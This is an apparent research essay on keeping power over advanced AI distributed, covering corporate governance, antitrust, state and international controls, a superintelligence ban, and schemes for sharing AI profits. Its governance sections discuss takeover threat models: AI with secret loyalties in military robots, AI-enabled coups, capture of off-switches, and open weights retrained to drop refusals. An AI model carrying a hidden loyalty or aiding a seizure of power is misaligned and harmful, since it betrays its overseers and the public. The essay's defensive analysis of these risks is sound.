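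The founders' share is new. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, and that the extra votes were meant to protect them from pressure by outside shareholders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares. On his figures, the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company. They keep their majority of the general vote even if they give most of those shares away. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use the special share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The share lapses if the group has fewer than three founders for 90 days.

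On paper, no single person controls Anthropic. Winning the general vote requires four founders, and removing a majority of the board requires the trust. This protects better against one rogue executive than Meta's structure, in which Mark Zuckerberg alone holds most of the votes. But the people who can act as a check are few and close to one another. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sits on a board that his sister Daniela chairs, and both belong to the founders' group. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the founders can also overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

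The employees' role is a check on the founders while Anthropic depends on thousands of people who can refuse or leave. If AI took over most of their work, the founders would need the support of far fewer people to overrule the trust, and managers would have chosen those people. This could happen fairly soon if the company's plans succeed. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI.

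Under a restructuring that OpenAI completed in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business, although it received only about a quarter of the shares. Most of the directors sat on both boards at the time, so they were largely overseeing themselves. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring on several conditions, including that directors consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding questions of safety and security. Both attorneys general monitor whether OpenAI keeps its promises and can go to court to enforce them.

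Neither structure determines who can give orders to the AI. OpenAI's board had the legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 but could not make the dismissal last. A board needs a way to enforce its decisions, such as AI systems that stop accepting instructions from a chief executive once the directors have voted to dismiss them. Whoever ran that mechanism could control who commands the AI, so operating it should probably require several people. In a fast takeoff, directors who met every few months might not know what they had to vote on.

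### Between companies

Antitrust authorities can block mergers, stop a dominant company from shutting out its rivals, or ask a court to break it up. Forethought favours what it calls vertical disintegration, in which different companies design the chips, train the models, adapt them and sell access to them. Google would lose the most because it does all of these things.

Antitrust can't do much about the narrowest parts of the supply chain. American law allows a monopoly unless a company gains or keeps it improperly, and ASML gained its monopoly by building a machine that nobody else could. An American court can fine foreign companies for harming American customers, but it would struggle to break up ASML, which is Dutch, or TSMC, which is Taiwanese, because their factories and staff are abroad. Even a successful break-up might achieve little, because half of ASML might not be able to make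 a lithography machine, whereas Standard Oil's refineries could run separately. Antitrust can do even less about China's hold on gallium, because it applies to companies and a government controls the exports.

The financial ties between AI companies and their suppliers are also hard to cut. After Anthropic's share sale in November, Zinner reports, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of TSMC also bought shares. Neither these new shares nor Amazon's and Google's carry a general vote, so forcing suppliers to sell them would barely change who runs Anthropic. The suppliers' influence comes from contracts. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on compute, and its contracts determine when it can draw on suppliers' financing and what happens if it misses rent payments. Zinner notes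 that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

Antitrust is too slow for a fast takeoff. The US government sued Google over internet search in October 2020, and a court decided on remedies in September 2025, without ordering a break-up. Antitrust law can also hinder safety efforts, because competitors who agree to slow down together may be breaking it. Antitrust would still be useful if it kept several strong developers in business until the takeoff began.

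Sharing access to the best models could work faster. Forethought recommends a different degree of sharing for each kind of capability:

| Capability | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Political and business strategy | Nearly everyone, or at least all political parties, auditors and foreign governments |
| Hacking | First the people who defend critical systems, then others |
| AI research | Employees and auditors, so that nobody can build a loyalty that others can't find |
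| Weapons research | A few users, under several branches of government |

A company could follow these rules for years and then stop once its model became good enough to matter. To prevent this, the outsiders would need a right to use the newest internal model and enough chips to run it. Without enough chips, an opposition party might be able to ask the model only ten strategy questions a day, and it could not compete with a president running a million copies.

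Open weights make sharing hard to reverse, but they also undo the company's safeguards. Anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, so it will help someone plotting to seize power as readily as it helps their opponents. Open weights would also offer less protection in a fast takeoff, when a lag of a few months could leave open models far behind the leader. The supply of new open models is concentrated too, since many of the strongest come from a few Chinese companies, and their government could tell them to stop releasing them. Owners of large data centres would also gain power, because most people can't run the biggest models at home.

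### Between companies and the state

A government that restrains AI companies also gains power over them, so it needs limits of its own. Forethought proposes that government AI never serve a party's interests and that no one person command enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through human officers who each control a small group of machines, or several officials could have to approve the use of large groups, with a court able to veto unlawful orders. More tentatively, Forethought suggests a ban on autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens.

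Forethought also wants armies to buy from several suppliers. If four companies each supplied a quarter of the robots, a secret loyalty in one company's AI would affect a quarter of the force. If all four had built their robots on the same model, a secret loyalty in that model would affect every robot. Forethought would also give each autonomous weapon an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI. The switches could stop a coup even in a fast takeoff, but a plotter who captured them could disarm everyone else. Splitting control of them among several officials reduces that danger but makes it harder to act in time.

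Existing American rules on AI mostly have purposes other than keeping control of it distributed. Under President Biden, the *National Security Memorandum on AI* framework restricted uses such as guessing a person's religion from biometric data alone, or letting AI make the final decision on someone's immigration status. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes a newer directive that requires rigorous testing of national security AI to make sure it is secure and reliable. Making these systems reliable does not protect against a president who wants an army that will always obey him.

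In June 2026 President Trump also ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to design a system under which developers would give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) criticises the secrecy around it. The system would let people outside the company see the model, but they would all work for the executive branch. It also would not cover a model that a company never released and used only for its own research, even if that was the company's best model.

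The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, relies on the companies to police themselves. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg had the idea and circulated the draft, which set no penalties and no timetable. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

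The companies have since agreed on dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company should have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

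An auditor could help if it had the access that Forethought describes and looked for hidden loyalties as well as ordinary safety faults. But each company hires its own auditor and can presumably choose one that asks for less access. The accord also offers little protection against a president working with an AI company, which nonplus considers one of the two most likely routes to extreme concentration of power. The task force that agreed on the dates is part of the president's administration, and the director of national intelligence chairs it.

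Legislators would be a more independent check. Forethought wants members of all major parties to learn what the strongest models can do, who is using them and how much compute each use takes. Congress could demand this information by subpoena or make it a condition of funding. The accord says that turning its steps into law may eventually make sense. In a fast takeoff, the wording of such a law would matter a great deal, because a two-month delay in Congress would help a company that may proceed until Congress objects but hold back one that must wait for approval from legislators of both parties.

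### Between countries

Countries that make chips, memory or lithography machines could refuse to supply anyone who tried to dominate the rest. This would give them leverage, but it would take effect slowly, because chips already installed keep running and a leader might not need new ones for months during a software explosion. In RAND's simulations, even strong denial of hardware prevented only about a ninth of extreme outcomes when AI was improving itself. The suppliers might also be unwilling to act. If the United States were the country trying to dominate, Taiwan and South Korea would have to cut off the ally that helps defend them.

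Another approach is to share authority over the strongest AI from the start. Forethought points to the Quebec Agreement of 1943, which created a joint committee of American, British and Canadian officials to manage work on the atomic bomb. The United States and Britain also promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent, and Britain consented a month before Hiroshima. After the war, the Americans no longer needed British scientists. A 1946 law stopped American officials from sharing most nuclear information. Britain gave up its veto in 1948 and tested its own bomb in 1952.

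An AI agreement could collapse in the same way once the leader had what it wanted from its partners. The partners would be safer if they held something the leader couldn't take back, such as a large share of the data centres, located on their own soil. A copy of the model would protect them for only a short time in a fast takeoff, unless they also had the chips and knowledge to improve it. The joint committee would also be a new point of control. If its members agreed, they could dominate every country that wasn't represented.

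UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a framework for managing AI risks that includes everyone. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he asked countries to develop one within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that "power on this scale cannot go unaccountable" and that the framework meant common minimum standards for the strongest systems, common ways to verify risks, and accountability for the companies (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

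The UN already has a scientific panel on AI and a forum where every country can discuss how to govern it. According to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, the panel warned in June that AI was "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt". But neither body can make a country or company do anything, and the United States and China can each veto action by the Security Council. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) notes that the industry is also split, with leading figures at Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX urging a slowdown while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead.

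Even if countries met the one-year deadline, a takeoff lasting a few months could begin and end before then. Inspectors already in place could at least warn everyone, and an inspectorate that can only publish its findings is unlikely to become a tyranny. One that could shut down any data centre on Earth would be much more effective, but it would come close to being what Bostrom calls a singleton.

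The Barbados summit also proposed regional pools of graphics processors to give poorer countries a basic level of compute. These pools would spread access to AI more than power over it. A country with a few thousand chips could run open-weight models and test other people's systems, but the largest developers use hundreds of times as much compute.

### Banning superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. A ban that began early enough and covered every country would prevent anyone from using superintelligence to take over. It would also prevent the fast takeoff that could defeat many other safeguards.

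The difficulty is deciding what to forbid. Regulators can't wait until superintelligence exists, so the bill also bans systems with certain "precursor" traits. A short list of traits would let developers get very close to superintelligence, while a long one would ban ordinary products. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the bill would ban ordinary products. In November Casar called for a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI. This would directly target the plan that Mowshowitz finds in Anthropic's filing, but developers already use AI to write much of their code, so the law would have to define when that help becomes self-improvement.

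A ban in the United States alone would not stop China. In Gan's scenario, the follower would catch up after about a year and then advance much more slowly than the leader had, because it would lack chips. So the ban might slow the world down for a while, but it would eventually put another country in front. A lasting ban would need China's agreement and a way to find secret projects, which gets harder as better algorithms reduce the compute they need.

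The new department would also have to decide which research was legal, and a president could pressure it to approve a friendly company's work and prosecute a rival's. Judges and legislators from both parties could supervise the department, as Forethought recommends for any central AI project. The military would need particular attention, because a ban that exempted secret government research would remove every competitor to the government, which already commands an army.

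## Which proposals would keep the benefits distributed?

If wages shrink, keeping several AI companies in business would not by itself replace the lost income. People would need some other claim on what AI produces, such as a company's promise, a tax-funded payment, a ration of computing time or shares of their own. These claims differ mainly in when people get them and who could later cancel them.

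### Promising away a windfall

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to giving away part of any profits too large to earn without a transformative breakthrough. The rate rises in brackets, as with income tax, but the brackets are set as percentages of world output. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on profits above that.

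Suppose one company earns 5% of this year's world output of $123.6 trillion. That is $6.18 trillion, nearly twice what the world's 500 largest companies earned together in 2025. The company would owe nothing on the first $124 billion, $11 billion on the next $1.11 trillion and $989 billion on the remaining $4.94 trillion. The total would be $1 trillion, or about $120 a year for each of the world's 8.3 billion people.

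| Profits as a share of world output | Amount owed per year | Share of profits | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $11 billion | 0.9% | $1.34 |
| 5% | $1.0 trillion | 16% | $120 |
| 10% | $2.2 trillion | 18% | $270 |
| 20% | $8.4 trillion | 34% | $1,010 |

An extra $120 would hardly matter to most Germans. But if the $1 trillion went only to the about 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, each would get $3.42 a day, more than doubling their income. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* outlines a body that would hold such money for all of humanity and pay the poorest first.

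The schedule would raise much less money if several companies shared the windfall. Ten companies that each earned 0.5% of world output would together make the same $6.18 trillion but owe only $49 billion, or $6 per person. A single company could therefore cut its bill by splitting up, unless the contract counted the parts together. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about loopholes and creative accounting, and say designing the monitoring and enforcement would be a significant task.

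A company can make this promise cheaply only while a windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060. They estimated the present value of the expected cost at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. (Discounting at their rate of 10% for 41 years gives about $1 billion.) The low cost matters legally because American courts judge a corporate gift by what it was expected to cost when the directors promised it. If a company now saw a 20% chance of owing the same amount each year, starting in ten years, the expected cost would be around $400 billion, and its shareholders would probably object.

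O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall. But the clause needs only a willing company, rather than a political majority, and its money can easily cross borders.

### How much would a tax have to raise?

Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, asks how capable AI must be before a government could fund a large transfer from the income AI generates. The benchmark is $12,000 a year for every American adult, or about 11% of GDP. The government can afford it if

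Θ × (1 − *c*) × *R* ≥ *B*

Here Θ is the share of AI income that the public captures through taxes or ownership, *c* is the share spent on running the AI and complying with rules, *R* is AI income as a share of GDP, and *B* is the transfer as a share of GDP. *R* depends on γ, the productivity of AI on the tasks that machines can do, where γ = 1 for automation before AI. Using Nayebi's figures for the US, *R* is roughly 0.14 × γ^1.52.

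Nayebi sets Θ at 14.5%, the effective federal corporate tax rate, and *c* at 60%. To reach the threshold for γ, AI would then have to be 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation. If the public captured a third of AI income, the threshold would fall to 3.2. Raising the public's share further would lower the threshold by less and less, so Nayebi sees no need for full nationalisation.

However, the 5.6 figure implies that AI income exceeds GDP, which is impossible. To raise 11% of GDP at those rates, the government would need AI income to equal 0.11 ÷ (0.145 × 0.4), or 190% of GDP. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for the other rates in the paper.

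| Public share of AI income | Nayebi's threshold for γ | AI income needed, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 9% (UAE federal corporate tax) | 7.7 | 306% |
| 14.5% (United States) | 5.6 | 190% |
| 17% (Singapore) | 5.0 | 162% |
| 20.6% (Sweden) | 4.4 | 133% |
| 22% (Norway) | 4.2 | 125% |
| 29.7% (Japan) | 3.5 | 93% |
| 33% | 3.2 | 83% |

So at the current American rate, no AI, however capable, could pay for this transfer. Even if AI earned all the income in the country, the public would have to capture at least 27.5% of it. This supports Nayebi's main point, that institutions matter as much as capability, more strongly than the paper does. A transfer of 5% of GDP would be barely possible at the American rate, since it would require AI income to reach 86% of GDP.

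The assumed link between capability and income is also doubtful. In the more usual version of Nayebi's equation, AI's share of income would shrink as AI improved, while human work remained a bottleneck, because AI's output would become cheap. Nayebi rejects this version because it would understate the importance of capability.

Market concentration lowers the threshold, because companies with few rivals can charge more than their costs and the government can tax the extra profit. In Nayebi's model, this profit as a share of output is θ ÷ ε, where θ is market concentration (the HHI on a scale from 0 to 1) and ε is how strongly customers cut back when prices rise. If ε is 1, the American threshold is 5.6 under perfect competition, about 5.1 with four equal companies and about 3.4 with a monopoly, but all three require more income than the country has.

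A monopolist's extra profit comes from its customers. At these rates, the government would collect only $5.80 of every additional $100 the monopolist charged them, so a direct tax on AI would raise the same money at much less cost to users. Nayebi does not recommend monopoly, and warns that it locks customers in, shuts out competitors and leaves governments dependent on a few suppliers. But breaking up a monopoly would also reduce tax revenue, so Nayebi wants governments to improve their taxes while they open up the market.

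### Public wealth funds

A government could also take shares instead of cash. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to impose a "one-time, 50-percent tax" on the stock of the largest AI companies, as he described it in a speech quoted by Thomson Reuters. The bill would cover companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Fortune (2026). A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would represent the public. Sanders expects the resulting fund to be worth $7 trillion, earn a 5% dividend and pay every American $1,000 a year.

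A 5% dividend on $7 trillion is $350 billion, and the payments to some 340 million Americans would use up $340 billion of it. That would leave very little for health care, education and housing, which the fund would also support, according to Newsday. Large technology companies also rarely pay dividends close to 5% of their market value.

Windfall Trust's *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks* summarises Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz's law review article, the basis for the bill. They prefer a tax paid in shares to higher income taxes because it also reaches foreign investors and companies can pay it without cash. The fund they propose would keep its shares permanently but could borrow against them.

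President Trump has been interested in voluntary stakes instead, but Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found no legal mechanism for giving Americans such shares. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government 5% of the company (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). At a valuation of $850 billion, that stake would be worth a one-time $125 per American.

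Windfall Trust warns that a government with a stake in OpenAI alone would have a reason to protect it from competitors and regulation. A fund that holds only AI developers would also miss the profits if they went to chipmakers or to businesses that use AI. Owning many kinds of company reduces that risk. Singapore already does something similar. Its corporate tax is only 17%, but the government can also spend up to half of the expected long-run return on its invested reserves.

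### Rations of compute

In 2024 Sam Altman suggested giving everyone a share of a future model's compute, which they could use, sell or donate. OpenAI says it is now supporting a study to develop a framework for a "Right to AI".

Dividing today's compute equally would not give anyone much. The roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would give each person 21 hours a year on one chip, worth about $50 at a rental price of $2.50 an hour. But an equal share could become very valuable if compute came to do most of the world's work. In Restrepo's model, the owners of compute end up with nearly all the income, so dividing the compute equally would divide income almost equally too.

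The chips would still be in somebody else's data centre, and the operator would have to honour the ration. Many people would sell their rations, probably to large companies, and in effect receive a cash payment that rose and fell with the price of compute. If they could sell only one year's ration at a time, they would at least keep their rations for later years.

### Letting everyone buy shares

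In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that ordinary companies develop AGI and that people and governments everywhere be able to buy their shares. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them, force foreigners to sell their shares or impose punitive taxes. Some data centres would be in other countries, partly so that those countries could seize them if the host broke these promises.

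Bostrom compares this with an American government project. Even if every American had an equal stake in the project, 95.8% of the world's people would have none, which gives a Gini coefficient of about 0.96. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, which is slightly more equal. People with no savings would get nothing from either arrangement unless somebody bought shares for them, which Bostrom suggests governments and charities could do.

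Letting people buy shares is also much less generous than giving them shares. If investors expect a company to become immensely profitable, its shares will be expensive, and new buyers will earn large returns only if the company does better than expected.

Bostrom's plan also conflicts with some of the other proposals. Sanders' tax is the kind of seizure that Bostrom wants governments to rule out. Bostrom counts ordinary taxes on profits as a further benefit of his plan, but a government that had promised never to impose punitive taxes might be unable to raise profit taxes when most people had lost their wages.

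### The commitments that exist

The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI, according to *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026). *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026) values its holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. That makes it the largest charity in the United States. It gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.02% of its assets. Its giving has since grown quickly, with $1 billion in grants approved over the past eight months and several hundred million dollars paid out, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界 (2026).

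Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Together, these pledges amount to about 8% of the company. The table compares them with the windfall clause and Sanders' bill, for a company that earns 5% of world output and pays out all its profits as dividends.

| Arrangement | Amount per year | Who chooses the recipients | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | $1.0 trillion | Whoever the contract names | The other parties to the contract |
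| OpenAI Foundation's 26% | $1.6 trillion | The foundation's board | Two state attorneys general |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | $0.5 trillion | Each founder | Probably nobody, until a founder hands over the shares |
| Sanders' 50% stake | $3.1 trillion | Congress and the commission | Courts, unless Congress changes the law |

The foundation's stake would therefore yield more than the windfall clause at this level of profit, and would yield something at lower levels too. But the foundation's mission, to ensure that AI benefits all of humanity, is so broad that an attorney general would find it hard to prove that any grant fell outside it. The founders have even more freedom. Both commitments also depend on which company succeeds. If Google earned the windfall, OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares might be worth little.

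### Companies that leave

Critics told The Center Square that Sanders' tax would drive AI companies abroad. A one-time tax on existing shares is harder to escape than a yearly one, but only if it comes as a surprise. A bill in Congress would give companies and investors warning. Windfall Trust adds that investors who had seen one seizure would expect another.

A developer can shift its profits abroad without moving its headquarters by licensing its model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and booking most of its income there. Nayebi proposes taxing payments before they leave the customer's country, wherever the developer has its headquarters. If a German manufacturer paid $100 to an American developer's Irish subsidiary to use its model, Germany could keep $15. This requires good records and often changes to tax treaties. It also works better if large countries act together, since a developer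 could refuse to serve a small one. A tax on compute has the advantage that data centres are big and easy to find, but companies can build new ones elsewhere.

Private commitments are less vulnerable to companies relocating. A well-drafted windfall clause would still bind a company that moved to Dubai, and its shareholders would still own their shares.

### People whom no tax reaches

Most people live in countries that have no leading AI company to tax. If the $350 billion from Sanders' fund were divided among everyone in the world instead of among Americans, each person would get $42 a year. American voters are unlikely to approve even that. Nayebi argues that the host country has no exclusive moral claim to the profits, because AI also depends on workers, data and minerals from many other countries. But those countries have no way to collect a share.

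They could still tax the gains from using AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* points out that adoption is fairly independent of development. The UAE and Singapore are among the heaviest users of generative AI, while the United States ranks 24th. If competition keeps AI cheap, much of the profit could go to the factories and offices that use it. This would help countries with good infrastructure and competent tax offices far more than it would help Mali. For the poorest countries, the windfall clause and the foundation are more promising because neither needs American voters' approval to send money abroad, although the recipients would have no vote on how much they got.

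### Would ownership last longer than a tax?

Transfers might stop once the recipients could no longer strike, fight or vote their rulers out. Bostrom notes that someone who owned 1,000 galaxies could give every living person ten solar systems by donating 0.1% of them. But he doubts that states, charities and philanthropists would behave as they do now after transformative AI arrives.

Giving people shares in AI companies early seems safer than waiting for a tax. A new tax needs a majority at a time when AI companies may be at their most powerful, whereas a shareholder gets paid unless somebody acts to stop it. Vice President JD Vance has said that Trump prefers "pre-distribution" to giving away cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Anthropic wants capital accounts and wage insurance now, but broad payments and new taxes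 only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels, according to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*. By then, workers would have lost much of their leverage. It would be safer to pass the law now and have the payments start automatically.

Much depends on who holds the shares. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend money, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he had the power to do so. The state owned the fund, so residents had no more right to the dividend than to any other item in the budget, and they lost the money even though they could still vote. Sanders' fund would have the same weakness.

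Individual ownership avoids this problem, but wealth can still become concentrated if people sell their shares. In the early 1990s Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people who needed money sold theirs cheaply, and a small group ended up owning much of the country's industry. A rule against selling the shares would prevent that. The shares would also need a guaranteed dividend, because founders with enough votes could decide to reinvest all the profits forever. In Bostrom's example, some shares carry one vote and others 1,000, so founders with 10 of the 1,000-vote shares would outvote the public's 90 ordinary ones by more than a hundred to one.

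Property is also only as safe as the courts that protect it, and a ruler with a robot army could confiscate shares as easily as cancel a benefit. Bostrom's best answer is to have powerful people in many countries own the same shares as everyone else, since they would resist a seizure that threatened their own wealth. That might protect ordinary shareholders as long as the ruler needed those people's support and had no way to seize only the ordinary shareholders' shares.
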